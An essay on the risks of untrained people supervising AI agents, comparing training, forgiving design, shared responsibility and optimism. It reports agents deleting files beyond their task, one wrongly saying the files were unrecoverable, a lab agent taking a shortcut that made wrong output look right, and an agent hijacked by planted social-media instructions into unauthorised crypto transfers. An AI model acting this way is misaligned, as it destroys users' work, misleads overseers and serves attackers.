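# What goes wrong when untrained people supervise AI agents

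## What supervising an AI agent involves, and who does it

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, to reach a goal a person has given it. The person who assigns the task is the agent's supervisor, who also decides what the agent may access or change, and has to watch it, check its work and stop it if something goes wrong. More and more supervisors are workers and consumers who have never managed anyone, written a program or checked a machine's work.

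On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, left Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working while he went to lunch. According to Sigmalive's *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026), he had asked it to update the page-number references in an old set of constitutional law notes. (Other outlets, including Tom's Hardware in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, describe the job instead as renumbering pages.) He came back to a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) gives in Polish translation. Claude had deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and his class notes from 2023. It had found one wrong citation but had not edited the old notes. Claude also wrote that the files could not be recovered, but Baude restored all of them through Dropbox, a file-storage service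 that keeps earlier versions of files.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that neither the model nor the interface is public, so a misread instruction, a software fault or permissions wider than Baude intended could have caused the deletion. The agent was able to delete a current syllabus while working on an old set of notes, so it had more access than the job required.

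### From one sentence to many actions

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions in a loop. Software sends a language model the supervisor's instruction and a list of tools the model can call, such as ones for opening a file, running a command, or sending an email. The model writes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next step. The supervisor may have typed only one sentence, and the model chooses every step after that. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of an action.

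An instruction to update the page references doesn't specify which file is the old set, which book or edition supplies the new numbers, whether to overwrite the original or save a copy, or what to do with leftover working files. The agent has to guess each of these. Most of the guesses may be fine, but even a routine one, such as how to tidy up the working files, can lead to a deletion. What led to the deletion in Baude's case is not public.

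Other accidents show the gap more plainly. By his own account in Futurism, a developer named Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop, which left open whether deleting files was part of the job. The agent treated a folder holding nearly two decades of family photos as empty and wrote a script that ran "rm -rf" on it, a command that removes a folder and everything in it. In another case, an agent doing a routine backup mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, for a temporary copy and wiped it to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. A backup calls for copying, so the wipe was overreach, an action beyond what the assigned task called for.

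More complete instructions would help, but only up to a point. Delegating a task means leaving the agent some discretion over how to do it, and a supervisor who wrote down every step would have written the program and would not need the agent. Clear limits can also fail. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but still lost 48,218 working files.

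### The six jobs of a supervisor

Supervising an agent involves six jobs: specifying the task, granting access, approving actions, monitoring, verifying the result and intervening. Microsoft, which sells agents, advises workers to build agents, delegate to them and manage them. Its advice covers job descriptions, feedback and performance reviews, but not limiting what an agent can access or undoing what it has done, which were the two jobs that mattered most to Baude.

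Specifying a task means telling the agent the goal, its limits and what counts as done. Most mistakes here are omissions, because people leave out whatever a colleague would take for granted, such as that a research assistant shouldn't throw away the syllabus. Jack Rowbotham, a product marketing manager at Microsoft, warns that agents "will take you literally" and recommends giving them a goal, some context, a data source and a description of what to expect. The advice is sensible, but the warning is only partly right, because an agent that deletes a syllabus when asked about page numbers isn't taking the request literally.

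Granting access means choosing which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them. A typical mistake is to give the agent access to a whole documents folder because picking out one file takes longer. The mistake is hard to learn from because nothing bad happens at that moment. Cross recommends giving write access only to the files the task needs, and enforcing the limit through the file system rather than the wording of the request. An agent confined to a folder of old notes could still have ruined the notes, but it could not have reached the syllabus.

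Approval means allowing or denying an action when the agent pauses to ask. A supervisor can wrongly allow an action by not reading the request or by not understanding it. A programmer who sees "rm -rf" in front of a folder's name might recognize that the command deletes the folder, and stop. Someone who doesn't know the command has little to go on except the agent's description of what it is about to do. A supervisor can also refuse harmless steps until the job stalls, which wastes time but doesn't delete files. The reports on Baude do not mention whether any such prompt appeared.

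Going to lunch was probably not much of a failure to monitor on Baude's part, since people hand over chores so that they can do something else meanwhile. Watching does not always help, either. By Cross's figure, the developer who had asked for copies lost his files in 103 seconds, or roughly 470 files a second. The more serious mistake is to leave an agent alone on a job where it can do something irreversible, or to run so many agents that nobody is following any of them. Microsoft says that one person can manage dozens of agents on repetitive, rule-based work, but that agents which act inside other business applications need more oversight.

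Verification is checking whether the finished work is correct and does what the supervisor wanted. A common lapse is to read the agent's summary without checking the work itself. A subtler one is to check only what was requested. Someone checking the page numbers in the old notes would not discover that a syllabus was missing from elsewhere on the disk. Baude found out because Claude reported the deletion in its message. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of the AI users surveyed said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer, but the survey recorded only how they described themselves and did not observe what they checked.

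The last job is to intervene by stopping the agent, reversing its actions or taking the work back. People get this wrong when they act too late, don't know how to stop the agent, or have no copy to restore. Letting the agent that did the damage repair it is also risky, as the wiped home directory shows. Cross points out that Baude's recovery worked because the version history was in a separate system that Claude could not alter.

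### Three kinds of inexperience

A novice supervisor lacks experience in at least one of three things: the subject of the task, using agents, and managing other people's work. A person can easily be an expert in one and a beginner in another.

Agents make it more common for supervisors to lack experience in the subject, because agents let people take on work they could not do before. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes a startup that had no chief marketing officer and gave a junior marketer AI to run entire campaigns. That marketer could be very good with agents and still not recognise a bad campaign plan. The case may not be unusual, since 58% of AI users in Microsoft's 2026 survey reported producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. This is a gain, as Microsoft says, but someone who could not have done the work before may also struggle to see what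 is wrong with it.

Baude's case suggests that expertise in a subject does little to make up for inexperience with agents, though the reports do not record how much he had used them before. He directs his law school's constitutional law institute and is very well placed to judge whether a note on constitutional law cites the right page. But that knowledge would not help him foresee that an agent working on one file might delete another. Technical skill isn't enough either. Davidov develops software for a living, but he was trying a newly released product.

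Microsoft wrote approvingly in 2025 that entry-level employees in the most AI-heavy companies "are managers from day one". Such an employee may use agents every day and know the subject from a recent degree, but have no management experience. They may never have had to explain to someone else what finished work looks like or decide how often to check on it. A department head with twenty years' experience may have the opposite problem, having never used an agent. Microsoft expects that person to do well, arguing that leaders already know how to delegate, guide and step in. Whether those habits carry over to supervising a machine is an open question.

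Each kind of inexperience seems likely to cause problems with different parts of supervision. People who do not know the subject will have the most trouble verifying the agent's work. Those new to agents will tend to make mistakes about access and approvals, which require a sense of what the software can do. People who have never been managers will more often write a poor specification or misjudge how closely to watch the agent. These pairings are approximate, and one person can be inexperienced in all three ways.

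### How many people direct agents

Most surveys count the use of any generative AI, including chatbots, so they can only set an upper limit on how many people direct agents at work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of those in work used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% the previous November, but it took up only 6.3% of total working hours. Regular use is less common. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study by Gallup and two workforce organisations in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. The share who directed agents at work in May was therefore at most about 45%, and probably well below that.

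Microsoft, which sells AI agents, predicted in its 2025 report that every employee would become an "agent boss", someone who builds, delegates to and manages agents. Its own survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries modestly supported the prediction. In the survey, 36% of leaders and 21% of employees could see managing agents becoming part of their job, or their team's, within five years. Only 40% of employees were familiar with agents, compared with 67% of leaders.

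A year later, Microsoft used a narrower measure. It surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries between February and April 2026, screened out anyone who never used AI, and classed 16% of the rest as "Frontier Professionals". These people reported advanced use of agents for complex or multi-step work, routine redesign of workflows around AI, and participation in shared AI practices at work. The 16% is not the share of workers who direct agents, because the survey excluded people who don't use AI and the label excludes people who give agents long jobs every day but never redesign a workflow.

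Microsoft also reported that the number of active agents in its office software grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026. It gave no starting number, so the current total is unclear. The figure counts agents, not people, and an agent is active if it is used on at least one day in four weeks. Some of these agents probably do little more than answer questions about a folder of documents, since Microsoft invites anyone to build that kind with one click.

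Figures on training are worse, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many people who direct agents have been taught how to do it. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 47% of leaders listed AI training for existing staff among their strategies for the next 12 to 18 months, but the 2026 report has no figure for how much training took place. The nearest evidence is indirect. Human Resources Director's *Most employees still use AI at beginner level* (2026) cites surveys in which most workers use AI for basic tasks even though access at work is broad. These workers are unlikely to have had much practice directing an agent through a long job.

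Today's supervisors may also be more experienced than future ones. Among Microsoft's Frontier Professionals, 36% work in IT roles and 44% are business decision makers. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that American workers who use AI are more likely than others to already have good jobs. If agents spread to other workers, the average supervisor will probably know less about software and managing than today.

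### Who could have prevented it

Several parties could have kept Baude's syllabus safe. Baude could have given Claude only a copy of the old notes, if the product he used allowed it. Anthropic, which built the agent, could have made it move files to a recoverable bin instead of deleting them, if it had not already tried to. An employer that puts an agent to use is the deployer and can restrict what the agent can access for all its staff at once. Dropbox, which had no part in the task, saved the syllabus because it automatically keeps old versions of files.

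Version history cannot undo a sent email or a payment, and it doesn't help with a wrong page number that nobody notices. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about who should be responsible for preventing such mistakes. It could be the person giving the instruction, the company that built the agent, or the organisation that put it to use. A single answer is unlikely to fit a vague instruction, an overly broad permission and an unchecked result equally well, so it makes sense to ask who is best placed to prevent each kind of mistake.

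## Four views on how to deal with novice mistakes

Writers on this question tend to give one of four answers. Employers, educators and advocates of AI literacy want to train the people who instruct agents. Designers and safety engineers would rather build agents that do little damage when untrained people use them. Some researchers who study human oversight want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. Others expect the problem to shrink as agents get better at working out what people mean.

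The views overlap, and they differ mostly over what to rely on first. One of the main arguments for training includes the caveat that education alone won't be enough, and the best-known advocate of forgiving design accepts that some activities call for a licence.

### Train the supervisor

In *Management as AI superpower* (2026), an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick argues that directing agents takes "management 101 skills", which many people already have and others can learn. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a class of mostly executive MBA students four days to create a startup with AI. Few had ever coded, but most of their prototypes had a working core feature, and he estimates that they got about ten times further than earlier students had in a semester without AI. He credits their years of practice at scoping problems,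 defining deliverables and noticing when a financial model or medical report was wrong.

The class had no comparison group without that background, and Mollick was judging what the students produced, not what their agents broke in the process. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, makes a similar claim, but only about people who could already program. He says that quite a lot of management experience transfers to "managing" coding agents.

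Mollick finds the skill in paperwork that long predates AI, such as a film director's shot list or the orders US Marines write before an operation. Good delegation documents answer much the same questions: what the job is for, where the delegated authority stops, what counts as done, what to deliver, what to show along the way, and what to check before reporting back. For Baude's law notes, that might have meant telling Claude to change the page references in one named file and touch nothing else, to show him the first five changes, and to confirm at the end that every other file was still there. Such a brief takes a couple of minutes to write, but only someone who knows an agent might touch other files would think to write it.

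No builder could have written it for Baude, because only he knew which notes he meant and what he wanted them for. This is probably the best argument for training. As Mollick puts it, "What's scarce is knowing what to ask for." One reader of the essay objected that managers often don't know what they want either, and that explaining a plan or evaluating the result makes them rethink it. If so, the user has even more to contribute, since an agent can't extract a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

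Another argument for training is that protection without understanding leaves people helpless. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, points out that existing AI literacy courses teach people to judge an answer before acting on it. That assumes the user sees the output, can reconsider before anything happens, and remains the one who acts. With an agent, all three assumptions can fail at once. Nama wants people to learn what authority they are granting, how to monitor and constrain an agent, who is responsible when it causs harm, and how outsiders can manipulate it through the material it reads. They should also know when they are dealing with an agent and how far to trust it. Otherwise users may remain "permanently dependent on systems they cannot see, constrain, or contest."

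The "debt" in the title is the gap that builds up when organisations roll out agents without teaching people to govern them. Nama argues that this gap compounds. Each permission a person grants without thinking makes the next one easier to grant, and people rarely revoke old ones. Agents also interact with other agents, which makes the whole system harder to follow. An organisation that skips the teaching once has nothing to build on the next time. The paper is conceptual and uses its evidence as illustration, so it gives a reason to expect the gap to grow but doesn't measure it.

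One of Nama's examples is a problem for the training view. Attackers planted malicious instructions in public social-media posts, and a consumer agent called OpenClaw made unauthorised cryptocurrency transfers when it processed those posts for its users. A trained user might have refused to connect a wallet, but training would not have let them see an instruction that only the agent read. Nama accepts that education has to come with better design and regulation. National curricula take five to seven years to update, while agents change within months, so Nama would put some of the teaching inside the product, where users would see it when a risk arises.

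Public bodies and companies already teach parts of this. The US Department of Labor published its *AI Literacy Framework* on 13 February 2026, and officials say it will help workers succeed in an AI-driven economy (Maurer, 2026, *DOL Releases AI Literacy Framework for the U.S. Workforce*). The framework has five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating outputs and using AI responsibly. "Directing" means providing context and writing clear prompts. None of the headings covers stopping an agent or undoing what it has done, which is roughly the gap that Nama describes.

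Dakan and Feller's *The AI Fluency Framework* (2025) comes closer to supervision. It teaches delegation, description, discernment (judging the AI's output and behaviour) and diligence (taking responsibility for how the AI is used), and it explicitly covers configuring AI to act for people later. Anthropic, which worked with Dakan and Feller on a course for students, describes its aim as teaching people to be "the human in the loop".

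Employers hear a similar message. Fisher and Touzani (2025), in *Weary managers of the world, get ready to learn a new skill*, tell managers that they will be accountable for the work of the agents they lead. According to *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (Microsoft, 2025), every worker will need to "think like the CEO of an agent-powered startup", and 41% of leaders expect their teams to be training agents within five years. When Microsoft asked AI users a year later which human skills become more important as AI takes on more work, half named quality control of AI output.

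Microsoft and Anthropic sell agents, and Touzani runs an AI company. Their support for training deserves some caution, because sellers spend less when users are responsible for avoiding mistakes than when the product has to prevent them. But people with no agents to sell also favour training. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI literacy is crucial for safe, inclusive and strategic AI transformation* (2025) argues that literacy matters more as people delegate more to AI. Tench's *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy* (2026), written for a Harvard education centre, adds that real choice over AI also requires understanding the business models behind it. Safeguards that stop deletions don't help users understand why a company wants access to their inbox.

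### Build agents that tolerate untrained people

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost a Mars probe, Phobos 1, after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The omission set off a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the probe began to tumble. The cognitive psychologist Don Norman asks in an essay on human error why anyone blamed the controller. If electrical noise had corrupted the signal, engineers would have faulted the designers for leaving out error correction. Norman argues that human error is at least as predictable as noise, so designers should plan for it in the same way.

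Norman makes the same point about a computer operator whom Exxon fired for erasing copies of thousands of documents related to the Alaskan oil spill. The operator said that none of the tapes carried a "Do Not Destroy" label. Norman answers that a system designed with people in mind would not have let the documents' survival depend on a label. Baude's syllabus was in much the same position. An agent should not need an explicit instruction to avoid destroying a file unrelated to its task.

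Safety engineers in industry reach a similar conclusion. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the American public health agency's guide to workplace hazards, ranks five kinds of protection by general effectiveness and advises employers to start with the most effective. The first three are generally more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". Training comes fourth, under administrative controls, because it requires continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. The last column below extends the ranking to an agent that can delete files.

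| Level | Workplace example | The same idea applied to deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Give the agent no way to delete anything |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Move files to a recoverable bin |
| Engineering controls | Install a barrier or ventilation | Let the file system block every folder except the one the task needs |
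| Administrative controls | Train workers or limit who enters an area | Teach users to hand over a copy |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves or a hard hat | Ask each user to keep a backup |

Elimination is harder than it looks here. The agent that destroyed Davidov's family photos wrote its own script to do it, so removing a delete button achieves little if the agent can still run commands. An agent can also destroy a document by overwriting it. When a task needs those powers, the builder has to use a substitute or a barrier instead. CDC warns that substitutes can bring new risks. If an agent moves files to the bin instead of deleting them, a user who asks it to delete confidential client files may not realise that they are still there.

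A file-system barrier like the one Cross recommends also has an advantage over a rule for staff, because nobody has to remember it. CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need minimal action from the user, prevent tampering and don't get in the way of the work. It adds that eliminating or substituting a hazard may be simplest and cheapest while a process is still being designed. That is a reason for builders to act now, before offices arrange their work around agents with full access. CDC still recommends teaching workers how to use whichever controls the employer chooses.

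Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes a stricter kind of protection called a forcing function, which constrains people's actions so that a failure at one stage stops the next from happening. One type, the interlock, makes operations happen in the right order, as when a microwave oven cuts its power the instant the door opens. A lockout keeps people out of danger, like the gate that stops someone fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. A lock-in stops people from leaving too early. For example, a program won't close until the user has decided whether to save.

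Interlocks, lockouts and lock-ins could all apply to a deletion command. An interlock would disable the command until the system confirmed that a restorable copy existed. A lockout would keep the agent out of any folder the user had not chosen for the task. A lock-in would keep the job open until the user had seen a list of removed files and either accepted the removals or restored the files. A novice could benefit from the interlock and the lockout without knowing what "rm -rf" means. The lock-in is weaker because someone still has to read the list.

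Norman also suggests protections that work without the user noticing. If a person chooses not to save a document when closing it, the program could secretly keep the contents and offer to restore them next time. He recommends sensibility checks too. Someone who means to send 1,000 dollars' worth of Korean won might type a million into the dollar field, and an intelligent system would flag the amount because it is far larger than that customer's normal transactions. Software around an agent could do the same when an agent working on page numbers starts deleting a syllabus, or when it starts deleting thousands of files in under two minutes.

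The most familiar protection is the "Are you sure?" box. *Errorproofing Lens*, a catalogue of design patterns from imaginari.es, counts it as a forcing function but warns that people who see it too often may learn to "always click OK". People also disable stronger protections that annoy them. Norman mentions operators who tied down the dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine when its operator lets go. Likewise, if a sandbox blocks half of what a person needs to do, they may turn it off and give the agent full access.

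Norman does not claim that design can solve every problem. He notes that driving, flying and medicine all require instruction and tests, and that pilots must also fly a minimum number of hours to stay in practice. His argument therefore leaves open whether directing an agent is more like using a microwave oven or driving a car. The answer may well depend on the job, since an agent that sorts a folder of copies needs much less from its supervisor than one that pays invoices.

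Some of Norman's rules have a more basic limit. His 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* is about slips, in which a person intends the right thing but does something else, such as mistyping a command. In many novice mistakes with agents, the person typed what they meant to type but left out something they didn't know was important. A good design can make the resulting deletion reversible, but it is much harder for a design to supply the missing instruction or show a junior marketer that the campaign plan is bad.

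Some researchers have also tried to address that part of the problem through design. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, an early paper by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, lists twelve difficulties that builders need to address. Users need a way to convey their goals, their preferences and what the agent should do differently next time. The agent has to show what it can do, what it is about to do and what side effects it has caused. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to fix a software bug makes a change that also removes an unrelated function. A novice who checks only whether the bug is gone would miss this, but a plain list of side effects might reveal it.

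### Share the duty between builders and deployers

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues written when GPT-4 was current, uses a hypothetical example to show how several parties can contribute to one mistake. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the product around it could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have required human consent. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it.

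Shavit and colleagues leave the division of responsibility open. They suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of it, while for a consumer diagnostic app, the company that offers the app may bear more. By that reasoning, a company has more responsibility to its users when they typically know less.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, makes the fullest case for taking the burden off users. Passi and Singh object to OpenAI's promise that "you're always in control" of the agent mode it launched for ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's reasons were that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it at any time. They think a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

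They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab tasks. The team runs each agent under fixed conditions and examines its output and the records of its work. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used the data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted error and looked correct. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

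Another task involved classifying whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, did a quick check by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But he also described an error that this check can miss. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot still looks plausible. A supervisor who doesn't know the subject would probably not think to make the plot, let alone check for a one-frame shift.

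Giving an agent more detailed instructions has drawbacks. The team argued over whether to use a minimal prompt, with just the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that also spelled out intermediate steps and file conventions. In a small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside a laboratory, it's fine for the prompt to give away the solution, but someone still has to work it out, which leaves less reason to delegate.

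From cases like these, Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight. Users need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, yet builders of the systems they studied put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Raw records are a poor substitute for such an account. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

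Without these conditions, users may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called "moral crumple zones". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person can absorb the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely.

Passi and Singh address their recommendations to builders and deployers. Builders should let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and should provide detailed controls and explain what each one does. They should also choose what to show based on the person and the task. An expert on a high-stakes job may need the full record, while a novice may do better with automated alerts and a simple summary. Deployers should secure access to records and independent review before they adopt an agent, and define in advance what counts as an incident. They should also name the people who can halt an agent or revoke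 its access, and give them the time, training and authority to do it. They should add team reviews and organisational audits so that oversight doesn't depend on one person.

The laboratory case casts doubt on the idea that careful people can simply check more. Its staff knew the subject, were looking for faults and had time to do it, and they still found that correct-looking output could hide a bad method. Novices would presumably catch less. But the report describes selected cases and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often such failures happen in everyday work. Passi and Singh also didn't test whether their recommendations help. The scheme leaves a gap for private users. Someone like Davidov, who lets an agent act freely on a family computer, has no employer to arrange audits or appoint a reviewer, so the builder would have to take on nearly all of the shared duty.

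*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument, though the two papers are not independent because Passi worked on both. Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies constantly tell users to review claims and double-check for mistakes but give them almost no means to do so. Users have to pursue a goal while checking the system's work, and may stop paying attention after enough approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues want builders to add friction at carefully chosen moments. They want deployers to rotate the people who oversee agents, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and protect the skills that long use of automation can wear away. This approach still includes training, but the organisation has a duty to provide it.

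Microsoft's 2026 survey loosely supports the emphasis on organisations. Factors such as culture, manager support and talent practices accounted for about 67% of AI's impact, compared with 32% for individual mindset and behaviour. However, "impact" here means benefits that workers reported themselves, and a company that is good at getting value out of AI is not necessarily good at preventing mistakes.

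### Expect the problem to shrink

No single writer seems to champion this view, which mostly appears in pieces. Part of it comes from Mollick, who otherwise stresses the manager's skill. He gave Claude Code one prompt asking for an old-fashioned adventure game, told it not to ask any questions, and got a complete game with its own artwork. Two more prompts were enough to test it and put it online. A few years earlier, he would have needed a detailed specification or a programmer. If agents can fill in that much themselves, a vague instruction becomes a less serious mistake.

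Mollick cautions that the game worked because he didn't need anything specific, while real work usually requires a specific result. One reader replied that this advice was already out of date. The reader wrote that Claude Code can interview the user with multiple-choice questions until it has a proper brief, then test its own work and revise it until the tests pass. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggested years ago that an assistant that asks good questions at the right moment could be easier to use than an app full of complicated settings.

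For a request like Baude's, such an interview could clarify much of what the instruction left open. It would do less to prevent overreach, because an agent is unlikely to ask permission for a deletion that it wrongly considers a routine part of the job. Self-checking has a similar weakness, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

Success rates have also risen quickly. Mollick cites GDPval, an OpenAI study that compared AI with experienced professionals on tasks that took the professionals seven hours on average. Other experts judged the results. At first they preferred the human work in most cases, but the GPT-5.2 models, which newer ones have since replaced, tied or won 72% of the time. Mollick uses this to work out when delegation pays. Suppose that a person tries the agent once and does the task alone if the result is bad. Then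 the average time saved is

time saved = (chance of success × time to do the task yourself) − time to request, wait for and check the agent's work.

Mollick allows an hour for checking and estimates that delegating saves about three hours. That fits if the request and the wait take roughly another hour, since 0.72 × 7 − 2 is about 3. At a 90% success rate the same formula gives 4.3 hours, so better agents make delegation more worthwhile even if supervisors learn nothing.

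The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every bad result and redoes the work. In GDPval, experts judged the results. A novice who accepts a bad result skips the seven hours of rework and appears to save even more time, but the error reaches a client or colleague. A higher success rate means fewer such errors, but the hours saved are a poor measure of how many remain.

The case also draws on history. People with no training in accounting or programming have built spreadsheets for more than four decades, and few would want to take the tool away from them because some of the formulas are wrong. Amateurs took up website builders and digital cameras in a similar way. Their early work was often poor, but the tools improved and the gains were large. Agents may be following the same path. In Microsoft's survey, 66% of AI users said AI had given them more time for high-value work. Heavy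 training requirements or strict limits would exclude some of those people, and rules that address the failures of today's agents may be obsolete by the time they take effect.

Passi and Singh accept that better agents will fail less often, but they don't expect failures to disappear. They argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. The comparison with earlier tools is also weak because an agent can send an email or make a payment itself, whereas a bad formula in a spreadsheet has no effect until someone uses the number. Even if the overall benefit is large, the people who gain may not be the ones harmed by the mistakes.

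### The facts that would decide between them

Several of these arguments rely on comparisons. Mollick treats directing an agent as much like managing an employee, and the optimists treat agents as the next spreadsheet. Researchers have spent decades studying new managers, spreadsheet users and non-programmers who write programs. How far their findings apply to agents depends on how much the differences matter, such as agents' speed and their ability to act on things the user isn't looking at.

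It also matters whether experience helps. If people make fewer harmful mistakes after a few months with agents, each user is a novice only briefly and will learn much of what they need through practice. If they mainly learn to grant more access and check less, experience could make things worse.

Nearly everyone except the strictest designers assumes that a person who sees an error has a fair chance of recognising it. Approval prompts and better records of an agent's work both depend on this assumption. If people often miss a harmful action even when it is in front of them, the case for removing or containing the hazard is much stronger. Training might help them recognise errors, but it can also teach them to describe good oversight without making them better at practising it. Training should therefore be judged by whether it changes what people allow, check and stop.

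How well tolerant design works depends on the drawbacks of its safeguards. A recoverable bin takes up some storage, while a tight sandbox can block useful work, and people disable protections that get in their way, as they did with Norman's tied-down switches. Shared duty depends on what institutions can enforce. A large employer can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no usable records, but a private customer has little leverage, and recommendations aren't binding unless a contract or law makes them so.

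The optimists' argument also requires total harm to stay small as use grows. That total depends on how many tasks people delegate, how often the agents fail and how much damage each failure does. If agents fail half as often but people give them four times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. The benefits may still grow faster, and the remaining failures may be minor. But people may trust better agents with riskier jobs, and then even a smaller number of failures could do more damage.

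## Do the mistakes of first-time managers carry over to AI agents?

Mollick and Microsoft both expect people who can manage employees to do well with agents. If directing an agent is a kind of management, first-time users are likely to make the same mistakes as new managers, which researchers have been recording for decades.

### How new managers go wrong

*Becoming the Boss* (Hill, 2007) draws on a study that followed 19 people through their first year as managers, and on later work with others. Hill was mainly interested in star performers who had been promoted. Most of them believed that the job gave them authority. Many controlled the work tightly because they thought this would get results, then found that talented people don't simply follow orders. One manager took three months to notice that they were having no effect on much of the team.

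A manager whom Hill calls Peter Isenberg took over a trading desk at an investment bank and began advising experienced traders to close particular positions. They demanded a reason for each instruction, and their answers got shorter. When he asked one of them a simple question about pricing, the trader stopped work for several minutes to explain and offered to say more at the end of the day. Once Isenberg began to listen, the traders taught him about the job and challenged his decisions less often.

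Cases like these show what kinds of mistakes happen, but not how common they are. The numbers come mostly from organisations that sell training. The Chartered Management Institute's *Taking Responsibility* (2023) reports that 82% of people who become managers in the UK have had no formal management training, and calls them "accidental managers". The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,524 employees with management experience and 2,018 without. Only a third of current managers had never had any training, so many evidently get some after they start the job.

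The institute awards management qualifications, and its comparison of trained and untrained managers relies on self-reports. 79% of trained managers said they ask for feedback on their own performance, compared with 69% of untrained managers. Workers were less negative than the institute, with only 18% rating their manager ineffective. Their main criticisms of those managers were that they didn't give feedback or regularly review people's workloads.

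Companies also tend to choose managers for skills other than the ones they will need in the job. According to Gallup, 65% of frontline supervisors in the US say they got the post through performance or years of experience. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) examined the results of such choices using sales records from 131 firms. The Peter principle is the idea that people rise until they reach a job they do badly. The data covered 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019).

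Firms were more likely to promote their best salespeople, but the better a new manager had been at selling, the worse their subordinates' sales tended to become. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Naked Capitalism, 2019) reports that workers with more teamwork experience, measured by how often they had shared the credit for a sale with a colleague, made better managers, but firms were no more likely to promote them. The researchers estimated that promoting people for their management potential could raise subordinates' sales by 30% (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2018). Shue cautioned that the estimate leaves out other effects, such as how hard people work when good sales can earn them a promotion.

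The result can come from how firms choose whom to promote, so it doesn't mean that selling well makes someone a worse manager. Suppose a firm promotes its top seller automatically but promotes an average seller only if that person is obviously good with people. The average sellers it promotes will then be the better managers, even if skill at selling and skill at managing are unrelated across the workforce. Firms don't usually choose people to supervise agents this way, so for those supervisors the finding supports only the weaker claim that being good at a job is poor evidence that someone can direct others who do it.

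### The claim that 60% of new managers fail

Articles on management often state that about 60% of new managers fail within two years. Wharton@Work's *Managing to Fail* (2024) credits the figure to Gartner, a research and advisory firm. It separately cites another source for the claim that 60% of new managers never had training. Business professors at the University at Buffalo link to a column in Inc. magazine as support for "nearly 60%". Freedman's *10 tips to help new managers* gives the period as 20 months and credits the Corporate Executive Board, a research company that Gartner bought in 2017.

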